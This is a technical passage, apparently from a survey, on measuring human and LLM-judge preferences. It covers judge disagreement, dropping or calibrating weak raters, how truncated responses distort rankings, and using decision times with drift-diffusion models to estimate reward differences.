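The first part is the consensus score $\mu_i$ multiplied by the judge's sensitivity to the consensus. The second describes systematic disagreement. $V_i$ is a short list of the model's hidden traits, and $U_k$ lists how much the judge likes or dislikes each one.

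Their example has three responses to a coding task. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert scores them 1, 0.5 and −1.5, while two general-purpose judges each score them −0.5, 1.25 and −0.75. The expert prefers A to B 62 per cent of the time, but the rate across all three judges is 31 per cent, so more data increases confidence in the wrong ranking, with B above A. All three judges have the same sensitivity to the consensus, so a model in which judges differ only in sensitivity cannot represent the expert's preference for A over B. The extended model estimates both the consensus ranking, with B first, and the expert's own ranking, with A first.

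The method does not determine which of the two to use. The consensus is defined as the average of the judges' scores, so it depends on who is on the panel. Because the general-purpose judges hold their view more strongly, experts would have to outnumber them by more than 3.5 to 1 before A came first. Yu and colleagues report that, on four real datasets, the method predicted held-out verdicts better and was more robust to noisy judges. However, it needs many repeated comparisons from each judge, and its intervals apply only to the judges on the panel. Someone still has to decide whether a dissenting judge has different tastes or has noticed a real fault, which matters most when the disagreement is about safety.

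### Weighting raters or removing them

Many evaluators drop their weakest raters. If the sensitivities are known, this never helps, but it may lose very little information. In the example with sensitivities of 2 and 0.2, removing the careless rater discards half the verdicts but only about 2 per cent of the information. When a rater has given too few verdicts for a reliable estimate of their sensitivity, removing them after failed golden questions may well be safer.

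Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping weak LLM judges when some correct answers are available. This is sound in theory, because a judge that is right 30 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 70 per cent of the time once the fit reverses its votes. Only a judge at exactly 50 per cent contributes nothing. More generally, an ideal forecaster who knows how each judge behaves cannot do worse by seeing more votes.

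Li tested this on four benchmarks with known answers and panels of 38 to 174 judges. Li used half of each benchmark to estimate the judges' accuracy and fit a calibration curve, which converts the panel's combined vote into a probability, and used the other half for testing. Before calibration, removing judges was clearly better. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, the three best judges together were right 80 per cent of the time and all 38 together 74 per cent. After calibration, the full panel had a lower average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) than the best five judges, 0.016 against 0.019. It also beat the best three and the best five on the other benchmarks.

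These losses are suspiciously low. Every wrong prediction has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3 per cent of predictions were wrong. The calibration curve takes only one number per pair as input, and it is hard to see how it could raise accuracy from 74 per cent to almost 98. Perhaps the correct response nearly always had the same label in the data, so the curve could predict that label and make little use of the judgements. A test in which each label is correct half the time would settle this. Until then, the theory supports keeping weak judges better than the experiment does.

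The theory also depends on having correct answers to check judges against. Without them, an evaluator can't tell a judge who is usually wrong from one who is usually right but outvoted, and reversing the second judge's votes would make most of them wrong.

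## Responses that are cut off

Weighting raters corrects for how well they judge, but not for how much of a response they saw. A response can lose its end in three ways. The language model may reach its operator's maximum length and stop mid-sentence, so no complete response exists. The rater may read only the beginning of a complete response, because the page shows an excerpt or because the beginning seemed enough. Or the rater may read everything, but the software that later trains or tests a model on the verdict may cut off the end.

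### Training on the opening alone

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on deliberately shortened responses. They took datasets of response pairs with recorded verdicts, kept only the first part of each response and left the verdicts unchanged. Language models wrote the responses in three of the datasets, Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. In the fourth, SHP, people wrote the responses and gave the verdicts. Qi and colleagues started each reward model from Google's small Gemma 2B model, trained it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula and tested it on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs with a known winner.

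| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Reward models trained on half of each response scored about as well on RewardBench as those trained on whole responses. With only a quarter of each response, scores fell by 3 percentage points for models trained on SHP, 6 for Skywork and 10 for the other two datasets.

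The paper offers only weak evidence that models align "even better" with truncated data, a possibility raised in its subtitle. The 6-point gain on RLHFlow comes almost entirely from RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the score rose from 60 to 84 while the chat and safety scores fell slightly. On Skywork at 40 per cent, reasoning rose by 11 points and ordinary chat fell by 10. Such large changes in opposite directions could come from unstable training just as easily as from truncation removing noise from the data, which is the explanation Qi and colleagues suggest. The published scores have no margins of error.

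They also trained a separate reward model for each of UltraFeedback's four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88 per cent with either the whole response or the first half, 79.5 per cent with the first fifth and 70.5 per cent with the first tenth. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the first tenth gave about half the improvement over guessing that the whole response did.

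Tuning a language model directly gave a similar pattern. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5 per cent on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. Tuning on whole Skywork responses raised this to 24.9 per cent. Tuning on only the first 50, 40, 33 and 25 per cent of each response gave 25.2, 24.9, 23.5 and 21.1 per cent respectively. Tuning on the first quarter therefore did not improve on the untuned model, but whole responses gained only 3.4 points, so this test had little room to show a loss from truncation.

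These experiments measure how well the opening predicts a verdict on the whole response, but the opening need not have caused that verdict. A model that writes a clear first paragraph usually writes a clear last one too, so the opening can predict a verdict that depended on the ending. A reward model can also use length to predict the winner. Qi and colleagues cut each response at a percentage of its own length, so the first half of a long response is still longer than the first half of a short one.

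The results also don't show what raters would choose if they saw only the opening. Suppose two responses to a mathematics problem begin with the same correct set-up, and one goes wrong in its last line. A rater who saw only the first halves could not tell which response was correct, and would have to call a tie or judge by tone. If such pairs are rare, a reward model could fail on all of them and still reach 88 per cent accuracy. Qi and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve benchmark results while moving a model further from what people value.

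### Raters who stop early

A direct test would show some raters only the openings and others the complete responses, then compare their verdicts. The closest evidence comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which recorded where raters chose to stop reading. In the study, 300 people recruited on Prolific judged 1,000 pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset, with three people per pair. The text was blurred until raters moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could log what each person had looked at.

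Raters skipped few words at the start of a response and more towards the end. On average they skipped 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often recognise the worse response early and see no need to finish it.

Raters who disagreed had looked at almost as much of the text as those who agreed, 57 per cent of the words compared with 58. This is only partly reassuring, because if all three raters miss a false claim in the last paragraph, they will agree on a wrong verdict. The study also left out the longest tenth of the items, where stopping early saves the most effort. Its raters could read on whenever the choice was close, but a rater who sees only an excerpt or has run out of time cannot.

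A leaderboard based on judgements of cut-off responses may rank models by how their responses begin. A model that states its conclusion first would have an advantage over one that builds up to it, even if raters who read both responses in full would consider them equal.

### Software that discards the end

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes how an accidental cut distorted a published result. Kirin tested whether a small classifier could tell from a language model's internal states which of two responses a person had preferred. The data again came from HH-RLHF, where the two texts in a pair share a conversation and differ only in the final response. The software kept only the first 384 tokens (words or word fragments) of each text, so in long conversations it removed the only part that differed.

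Of the 8,000 held-out pairs, 649, or 8.1 per cent, were identical after the cut. The cut made 615 of these pairs identical, and the other 34 had been identical from the start. The classifier necessarily gave both texts in such a pair the same score. Since the test counted a pair as correct only if the preferred text scored higher, all 649 counted as errors. An earlier version of the paper therefore reported an accuracy of 56.5 per cent, although the classifier was right on 61.5 per cent of the pairs that still differed. Counting each tie as half correct gives 60.6 per cent, the same accuracy that Kirin obtained by keeping the last 384 tokens instead of the first.

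Raising the token limit reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a separate test set of 8,552 pairs, 125 were identical with a limit of 768 tokens and 68 with a limit of 1,024.

When a reward model trains on such data, pairs that are identical after the cut have no effect on the training, because both texts get the same reward and the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a probability of one half whatever the network has learned. Pairs that keep part of the response can do harm, and a count of identical pairs does not detect them. If a rater rejected a response because of a mistake near the end, and the cut removes the mistake, the network learns to prefer one opening to another even though neither has a fault.

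Keeping the end of the text works for HH-RLHF because the responses come last, although the longest conversations lose their beginnings. If a short prompt has a long response, the same setting could remove the prompt and the start of the response, so the software would have to shorten the conversation and the response separately.

### Models that reach their length limit

When the model itself stops too soon, the rater sees the whole response, and a low rating may be entirely fair. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) checked how LLM judges treat such responses in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They wanted to choose between two small language models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, as a coach for dental hygiene students. Versions of each model, trained on different amounts of data, wrote feedback on 200 scenarios. Responses were limited to 1,536 tokens, three times the median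 length of the training examples.

Thirty-five responses reached the limit. Five LLM judges graded these and 365 complete responses from the same two versions of the model, scoring each response from 0 to 1 on several criteria. The table gives the mean grade for complete responses, then for truncated ones.

| Judge | Instruction following | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.96, 0.27 | 0.98, 0.44 | 0.84, 0.81 |
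| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.48 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.99, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.63 | 0.93, 0.88 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.99, 0.61 | 0.80, 0.74 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 0.86, 0.69 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.94, 0.94 |

The judges differed widely in how much they penalised truncation. Granite 4.2 30B hardly lowered its grades except for instruction following, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded truncated responses slightly higher on completeness than untruncated ones (0.81 against 0.78).

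All 35 truncated responses came from Qwen3-8B, however, and in nearly all of them the model had given its feedback and then carried on with repeated, unrelated or invented text until it hit the limit. The judges were therefore mostly reacting to surplus text, which would explain why relevance fell so much further than correctness. A response that breaks off before its conclusion might get quite different grades. The comparison also has no confidence intervals and uses separate grades instead of pairwise verdicts.

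Even so, the truncated responses affected the choice between the two models. Among the versions trained on 2,000 examples, Granite-4.1-8B was reliably better than Qwen3-8B on instruction following and relevance. Without the truncated responses, neither difference met the researchers' standard of evidence.

### What truncation costs in points

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's responses break off 10 per cent of the time, and A then loses 90 per cent of the comparisons. B always finishes. A's overall win rate is

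$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.46.$$

The gap is $\ln(0.46/0.54) = -0.16$, which puts A about 28 points behind on the 400-point scale. That is most of the 34 points between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

If models A and B are otherwise equal but some of A's responses are cut off, A's rating falls below B's by roughly $695\,t\,(L-0.5)$ points, where $t$ is the share of A's responses that are cut off and $L$ is the share of comparisons involving those responses that A loses. When $L$ is 0.9, each additional percentage point of cut-off responses widens the gap by nearly 3 rating points. If raters are inattentive and prefer the complete response only 60 per cent of the time, the gap is just 7 points when 10 per cent of A's responses are cut off. If B's responses were cut off as often as A's and raters disliked it as much, the two losses would cancel.

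### Choosing a remedy

An evaluator can treat the truncation as a fault in the response, exclude the pair, add a truncation term to the Bradley–Terry fit, or regenerate the response with a higher length limit. These methods measure different things and can even rank two models in opposite orders.

The equal models above are too simple to show this, because real models break off mostly on prompts that need long responses. Suppose a fifth of the prompts need long responses, and A would win 75 per cent of the comparisons on them if it always finished. A breaks off on half of these prompts and loses 90 per cent of the comparisons in which it breaks off. A and B are equal on the other prompts.

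| Treatment of truncated responses | A's win rate | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as a fault | 48.5% | −10 points |
| Exclude the pairs | 52.8% | 19 points |
| Add a term for truncation | 52.8% | 19 points |
| Generate again with a higher limit | 55.0% | 35 points |

Counting truncation as a fault measures how well the model serves people under the test's length limit. This is the right choice if users face the same limit, since a response that stops before the answer is no use to them. If the evaluator chose a low limit to save money, the 10-point deficit is partly a result of that choice.

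Excluding pairs with a cut-off response means comparing the models only on prompts where both finished. In the example, this removes half of the long prompts, where A does best, so A's lead comes out too small. As with skipped pairs, weighting can correct for this. Counting each remaining verdict on a long prompt twice restores the lead of 35 points, if A's responses are cut off at random among the long prompts.

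A truncation term works like the style terms in Arena's fit, and estimates how the models would compare if both responses were complete. With only two models, it gives the same gap as exclusion. In a larger fit, it assumes that being cut off lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model loses its last sentence and another fills a page with repetition.

Generating the response again with a higher length limit shows how the models compare when they have room to finish. This requires new verdicts, and both models should get the higher limit because it might help B as well. Regenerating would not have helped much with Qwen3-8B's dental feedback, where the extra length would probably have produced more repetition.

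The benchmark *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) includes several of these treatments, although it measures correct decisions rather than pairwise verdicts. In each task, a language model must decide whether to act on a user's preferences, ask a question first or propose relaxing a requirement. The researchers gave 8,640 tasks to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and repeated failed attempts with limits of up to 6,144 tokens. In the last round, 515 of 577 attempts finished. At the end, 185 responses, or 2.1 per cent, were truncated.

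Accuracy is 83.5 per cent if the 185 truncated responses are counted as failures and 85.3 per cent if they are excluded. If all of them had been completed correctly, it would be 85.6 per cent. The researchers caution against treating the complete responses as an unbiased sample, because truncation affected 5.2 per cent of the largest tasks and 0.03 per cent of the smallest.

The same kind of bound works for pairwise verdicts. In the example with long prompts, if A always finished, it would win between 47.5 per cent of all comparisons, if it lost every pair in which it had broken off, and 57.5 per cent, if it won them all. This would put A between 17 Elo points behind B and 53 points ahead. The range is wide, but calculating it requires no assumption about why A breaks off.

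For most leaderboards, regenerating a cut-off response is probably best if the evaluator set the length limit, and counting the cut-off against the model is best if the limit is part of the product being tested. In either case, the evaluator should record which responses reached the limit, because this isn't always clear from the text.

### Why the direction is unclear for safety

When raters judge which response is safer, it is hard to predict which response a cut will favour. A refusal is usually clear from the first few words, so losing the rest changes little. Dangerous detail may come much later, after an introduction and a warning, and a rater who sees only the opening would then consider the response safer than it is. If a response instead begins by describing a dangerous method and ends by explaining why nobody should try it, losing the ending would make it seem less safe than it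 is.

The effect of a cut on safety comparisons also depends on its cause. If a model reaches its length limit just before the dangerous step, the truncated response is less harmful than the complete one would have been. A verdict in its favour is correct for that text but misleading about the model, which might supply the missing step under a higher limit. If software removes the dangerous step after the verdict, the training data contain a harmless opening labelled as the loser of a safety comparison. A reward model trained on many such pairs may learn to give low scores to harmless openings, including those of useful responses to legitimate questions.

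In Qi and colleagues' experiments, moderate cuts did not consistently raise or lower safety scores. With half of each response kept, the RewardBench safety score rose by 2 points for UltraFeedback and 1 for SHP, and fell by 1 for Skywork and RLHFlow. With a quarter kept, it fell for all four, by 2 to 7 points. These losses are small, but RewardBench's safety pairs are a weak test for harm that appears late in a response, because they mostly compare a refusal with a response that complies, and the opening already shows that difference.

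Preference tuning may make the opening of a response a poor guide to the rest. Qi and colleagues compared a model before and after DPO tuning and found that the two versions differed most in the first tokens of a response and less in later ones. When the continuation is less careful than the opening, a rater who has read only the opening will overrate the model's safety, so raters who judge safety need to see the end of any response that does not plainly refuse.

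## Decision time as a measure of how strong a preference is

A verdict records which response won but not by how much. A rater who rejects a useless response at once and a rater who hesitates for a minute between two good ones each record a single win. Their decision times differ, however, and an evaluator can log these without the extra effort that a confidence rating requires from the rater. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) derives a way to train reward models on verdicts and decision times together. "Response time" is the psychologists' term for decision time, not the time the language model takes to respond.

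Verdicts carry the least information when the better response nearly always wins. At a gap of 4, it takes about 14 times as many verdicts to estimate the gap as precisely as for an even pair. The same problem arises in training a reward model, because once the model gives the winner a much higher reward than the loser, the verdict hardly changes the network any further, whether the true gap is 4 or 8. In slides on the paper, Sarmasarkar calls this a vanishing gradient.

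### The drift-diffusion model

Inferring the strength of a preference from a decision time requires a model of how the rater decides. Psychologists mostly use the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the accumulation of noisy evidence. Sawarni and colleagues use a simple version called the EZ diffusion model.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the rewards of the first and second response. The rater first spends some time taking in the two responses, the non-decision time $t_{\text{nd}}$. Then the evidence starts at zero and changes according to

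$$E(\tau) = \Delta\,\tau + B(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the time since the start and $B(\tau)$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance after time $\tau$ is $\tau$. The steady part, $\Delta\,\tau$, is the drift. With $\Delta = 0.5$, a hundredth of a time unit moves the evidence up by 0.005 on average, while the noise moves it up or down by about 0.1. Any single step is therefore nearly all noise, but over a longer time the drift adds up and the noise partly cancels.

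The rater decides when the evidence first reaches one of two bounds. At $+a$ the rater chooses the first response ($Y = 1$), and at $-a$ the second ($Y = -1$). Reaching a bound takes time $T$, and the total measured time is $t_{\text{nd}} + T$. Wider bounds make the rater slower and more accurate.

The probability of each verdict follows from a property of this random walk. The average of $e^{-2\Delta E(\tau)}$ stays at 1 however long the walk goes on, including at the moment of decision. If $p$ is the probability that the first response wins, then

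$$p\,e^{-2a\Delta} + (1-p)\,e^{2a\Delta} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\Delta}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a gap of $2a\Delta$, so an evaluator who ignores the decision times is left with exactly the Bradley–Terry model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the bounds at ±1/2, which makes the gap equal to the reward difference. Sawarni and colleagues set them at ±1, so their gap is twice the reward difference.

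Raters might also differ in sensitivity because their bounds differ in width. Doubling the width of a rater's bounds doubles the gap in the formula, so the verdicts follow the rewards twice as strongly. Decisions then take two to four times as long, depending on how close the pair is.

The mean decision time is just as easy to find. The noise averages to zero, so the average evidence at the moment of decision is the drift multiplied by the mean decision time. But the evidence at that moment is always $+a$ or $-a$, so its average is also $a$ times the mean verdict. Setting the two equal gives

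$$a\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[T], \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(a\Delta)}{\Delta},$$

because the mean verdict, $2p-1$, equals $\tanh(a\Delta)$. For two equally good responses the mean time is $a^2$. With the bounds at ±1, the unit of time is therefore the average time a rater needs for an even pair.

| Reward difference | Gap | Better response wins | Mean verdict | Mean decision time |
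|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.482 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.250 |

When the reward difference rises from 2 to 4, the better response's win rate rises by less than 2 percentage points, which would be very hard to detect, while the mean decision time halves. When the difference rises from 0 to 0.5, the win rate changes clearly but the decision time changes little.

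A single decision time is weak evidence of how strong a preference is. For an even pair, decision times have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82. At a reward difference of 2, the mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so a decision that took 0.5 units could easily come from either pair. Under this model, the time also doesn't help distinguish correct from mistaken verdicts on the same pair, since both take equally long on average.

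### Dividing verdicts by times

With the bounds at ±1, the equation for the mean time rearranges to

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

The reward difference is the mean verdict divided by the mean decision time. In the table, 0.462/0.924 gives 0.5 and 0.964/0.482 gives 2.

If many raters judge the same pair, an evaluator can estimate the reward difference by dividing their average verdict by their average decision time. Suppose 100 raters judge a pair with a reward difference of 2. On average, fewer than two of them pick the worse response, and an estimate from verdicts alone depends entirely on how many do. Its standard error is about 0.38, and in one case out of six nobody picks the worse response, so there is no finite estimate. Dividing by the mean time gives a standard error of 0.14, and the estimate is always finite.

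Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this relation before Sawarni and colleagues did, in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. In a preference-based bandit problem, an algorithm chooses which pairs to show and tries to find the best option within a fixed number of questions. "Linear" means that the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features. In simulations on three real-world datasets, Li and colleagues found that adding decision times to verdicts made learning significantly faster. According to their analysis, the benefit comes from pairs where the preference is strong.

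That setting suits a short list of options that the algorithm can ask about repeatedly. The theoretical guarantee holds as the number of verdicts on each pair grows, and its error bound depends on the pair with the strongest preference in the set. Reward-model data usually have only one verdict per pair, nobody chose the pairs to be informative, and the reward is not linear.

### A loss for one verdict per pair

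With one verdict and one time per pair, there is nothing to average. Dividing the single verdict by the single time would be a bad idea, because a verdict that happened to come very quickly would produce an enormous reward difference. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with a second network that predicts the mean decision time $\hat m$ for each pair from its features. The obvious next step is to choose the reward model that minimises

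$$\sum \bigl(Y - \Delta\,\hat m\bigr)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all pairs and $\Delta$ is the reward difference that the model gives the pair. If $\hat m$ is correct, the best $\Delta$ for each pair is the mean verdict divided by the mean time.

Any error in $\hat m$ carries over into the fitted rewards. If the true difference is 2 and the predicted mean time is 10 per cent too high (0.530 instead of 0.482), the fitted difference is 1.82. Such errors are likely because the mean time is a nonlinear function of the reward difference, even when the reward itself is linear.

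Their remedy is to subtract a correction. Let $\tilde\Delta$ be a rough first estimate of the reward difference, for example from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The new loss is

$$\sum \bigl(Y - (T-\hat m)\,\tilde\Delta - \Delta\,\hat m\bigr)^2.$$

The term $T - \hat m$ is the amount by which the rater was slower than predicted. If the predictions are right, it averages to zero and changes nothing on average. If they are too high, it is negative on average and pushes the fitted difference back up. For a flexible reward model with plenty of data, the remaining error is

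$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac{(m-\hat m)(\Delta-\tilde\Delta)}{\hat m},$$

with $m$ and $\Delta$ now standing for the true values. It is the product of the two first-stage errors, so it vanishes if either estimate is right, and it falls to about a quarter if both errors are halved. In the example, if the predicted time is 10 per cent too high and the rough reward difference 10 per cent too low, the fitted difference is 1.98 rather than 1.82.

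Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. Formally, at the true values, small changes in the first-stage estimates must have no first-order effect on the slope of the loss with respect to the quantity of interest, here the reward.

The developer first fits the rough reward model to the verdicts and the time network to the decision times, then holds both fixed and trains the final reward model on the orthogonal loss. The time network is optional, because $\tanh(\tilde\Delta)/\tilde\Delta$ also predicts the mean time if the drift-diffusion model is right.

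Using different halves of the data for the two stages is safest, because a network that has partly memorised a rater's decision time makes the correction too small. For general reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that errors in the first stage affect the final error only through higher-order terms, so the method learns about as fast as if the mean decision time for every pair were known. The guarantee is weaker when both stages use the same data.

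### How much the decision times add

For linear rewards, the gain in precision has an exact formula. Let $X$ be the difference between the two responses' features and $\theta$ the weights to estimate, so that $\Delta = \theta\cdot X$. In large samples, the covariance of the estimated weights is $1/n$ times

$$V_{\text{verdicts}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[4p(1-p)\,XX^{\top}\bigr]^{-1}$$

for the ordinary fit and

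$$V_{\text{orthogonal}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[m^2XX^{\top}\bigr]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[m^3XX^{\top}\bigr]\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[m^2XX^{\top}\bigr]^{-1}$$

for the orthogonal one. If all pairs have the same reward difference, these reduce to $\cosh^2\Delta$ and $\Delta/\tanh\Delta$. The first grows exponentially and the second almost in proportion to $\Delta$.

| Reward difference | Variance, verdicts only | Variance, with times | Ratio |
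|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.38 | 1.31 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 2.07 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 746 | 4.00 | 186 |

The ratio is also the number of verdicts without decision times needed to match one verdict with a decision time. At a reward difference of 4, that number is 186.

Sawarni and colleagues emphasize this exponential improvement, but it requires nearly all pairs to be lopsided. Real data also contain close pairs, and a linear model can learn the weights from those and extrapolate. If there is a single feature and the reward differences are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the variance of the estimated weight is about 79 from verdicts alone and 9.6 with decision times added, a ratio of 8 instead of 186. Doubling the range to 8 raises the first variance about eightfold and the second a little more than twofold, so the advantage still grows, but not exponentially.

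Decision times add almost nothing for close pairs. A 100-point lead on a leaderboard corresponds to a reward difference of 0.29, and at that difference verdicts alone need only about 6 per cent more comparisons than verdicts and times together for the same precision. The two leading models on Arena's list are 7 points apart, a reward difference of 0.02. Decision times would therefore help little in ranking the top models, unless the models differ much more on single prompts than overall. The times are more promising for reward models, which have to learn how bad poor responses are.

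### Experiments with simulated raters

Sawarni and colleagues compared three losses: the ordinary logistic loss on verdicts, the plain squared loss with predicted times, and the orthogonal loss. They tested them in three settings, all with verdicts and decision times simulated from the drift-diffusion model.

The first setting had linear rewards with 5 or 10 features. The true weights were drawn at random, with ten datasets for each size of the weights, and the error was the distance between the estimated and true weights. The error of the logistic loss grew rapidly as the true weights became larger, and the orthogonal loss had the smallest error throughout.

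In the second experiment, the true reward was a neural network with random weights. One version also varied the bound $a$ and treated it as unknown. An unknown bound is not a problem if it is the same for everyone, because the mean verdict divided by the mean time is then $\Delta/a$, which is proportional to $\Delta$. When the bound is unknown, the orthogonal loss uses the ratio of a predicted mean verdict to a predicted mean time in place of the rough reward difference. The table gives results for 2,000 training pairs. Regret is the reward lost by picking the option that the fitted model scores higher.

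| Bound | Error: verdicts only | Error: plain squared | Error: orthogonal | Regret: verdicts only | Regret: plain squared | Regret: orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

The orthogonal loss cut the mean squared error by 29 per cent at the narrowest bound and by half at the widest. This fits the theory, since wider bounds make verdicts more certain and so less informative about the size of the difference between two responses. But it cut regret by only 15 to 18 per cent at those two bounds. Nearly all of that reduction came from using decision times, since the plain squared loss, which also uses them, had almost the same regret and was slightly better at two of the eleven bounds tested. The correction therefore adds little for picking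 the better of two responses and is more useful for estimating how much better it is. The published figures have no margins of error, so the smallest differences may well be due to chance.

The third setting used images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of about 500,000 images that diffusion models generated from text prompts. Sawarni and colleagues treated the output of PickScore, an existing reward model for such images, as the true reward. They simulated a verdict and a decision time for each pair from the difference between the two images' rewards. They trained a four-layer network on embeddings of the prompt and image, which are lists of 1,024 numbers from the model CLIP. They repeated the training three times for each amount of data and tested on 10,000 further pairs. The orthogonal loss had clearly lower error and regret than the other two losses, according to the paper, which shows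 these results only as curves.

Sawarni and colleagues call this setting semi-synthetic because the prompts and images are real but the experiment uses no human decision times. All three settings therefore show that the method works when raters all have the same rewards and bounds and decide exactly as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but not whether people do decide this way. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that all raters have the same preferences.

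### A simpler loss with weaker assumptions

Two months after the first version of that work, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, proposed a loss that needs no predicted times. For each pair, let $g$ be the model's value for the ratio of the mean verdict to the mean time. The loss is

$$\sum\left(\frac{T}{2}\,g^2 - Y g\right).$$

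For a single observation, this loss is lowest at $g = Y/T$. Averaged over many observations, it is lowest at the mean verdict divided by the mean time, which is the ratio the evaluator wants. Echenique and colleagues prove that any other $g$ raises the average loss by half the mean time multiplied by the squared error in $g$, so the true parameters minimise it. No other parameters do, as long as different parameters give different ratios.

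For a leaderboard, the reward difference is one model's score minus its opponent's, which we can call its lead. The loss then gives a linear equation for each model: its wins minus its losses must equal the sum, over its comparisons, of the decision time multiplied by its lead. A computer can solve these equations in one step, without the repeated rounds of Zermelo's method. With only two models, a model's lead is its wins minus its losses, divided by the total decision time. If A beats B 73 times out of 100 and the decisions take 92 units of time in total, A's lead is 46/92, or 0.5.

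Under the drift-diffusion model, minimising the simple loss of Echenique and colleagues is maximum likelihood estimation from the verdict $Y$ and the decision time $T$ together. With the bounds at ±1, the joint probability of $Y$ and $T$ depends on the reward difference $\Delta$ only through the factor $e^{Y\Delta - T\Delta^2/2}$, and the negative logarithm of this factor is exactly their loss. In the slides, Sarmasarkar dismisses maximum likelihood as intractable because the formula for the distribution of decision times contains an infinite series, but the series does not change with $\Delta$ and so does not affect the joint estimate.

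For linear rewards, its large-sample covariance is $\mathbb{E}[m\,XX^{\top}]^{-1}/n$, which is never larger than that of the orthogonal loss. In the example with reward differences spread evenly from 0 to 4, the variance is 8.4, compared with 9.6 for the orthogonal loss and 79 for verdicts alone. If raters follow the drift-diffusion model, the two-stage procedure has no obvious advantage over this.

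The framework also covers raters who don't follow that model exactly. In many experiments with difficult tasks, mistakes are faster than correct answers, which the basic model cannot reproduce. An extended version lets the evidence start at a random point between the bounds, so a rater who starts near the wrong bound may reach it quickly. The framework also covers race models, in which evidence accumulates separately for each option and the first option to reach its threshold is chosen. These models allow more than two options. In each case, the evaluator derives the ratio of mean verdict to mean time as a function of the preferences and uses that function in place of $g$.

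Echenique and colleagues say that their method requires no assumptions about distributions. This is true of the loss, which gives the right ratio whatever the distributions. But turning the ratio into a reward difference requires a model of the decision, and a wrong model will give wrong rewards.

### Measured decision times

The main application in Echenique and colleagues' paper uses decision times from real people, unlike the simulations above. The data come from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues (2019) on intertemporal choice, in which the options differ in when they pay out. For each participant, Echenique and colleagues fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40. On average, 6 per cent of the predictions were wrong. The drift-diffusion model did better than a race model. Including decision times improved the predictions and made participants appear more patient than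 they did from their choices alone.

They also report that 95 per cent of the decision times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, and take this as a sign of accuracy. But it suggests instead that the predicted spread is too wide, because a normal distribution would have 68 per cent in that range and an exponential one 86 per cent. The model seems to predict choices better than it predicts how much decision times vary.

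Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning for Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, recorded 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts. An eye tracker logged how long each person took and how long they looked at each feature of a contract. Instead of the drift-diffusion model, they used the Bradley–Terry formula for the choices and a separate distribution for the times. In the simplest version, the times follow an exponential distribution whose rate $\lambda$ satisfies

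$$\ln\lambda = c_1\,|\Delta| + c_2.$$

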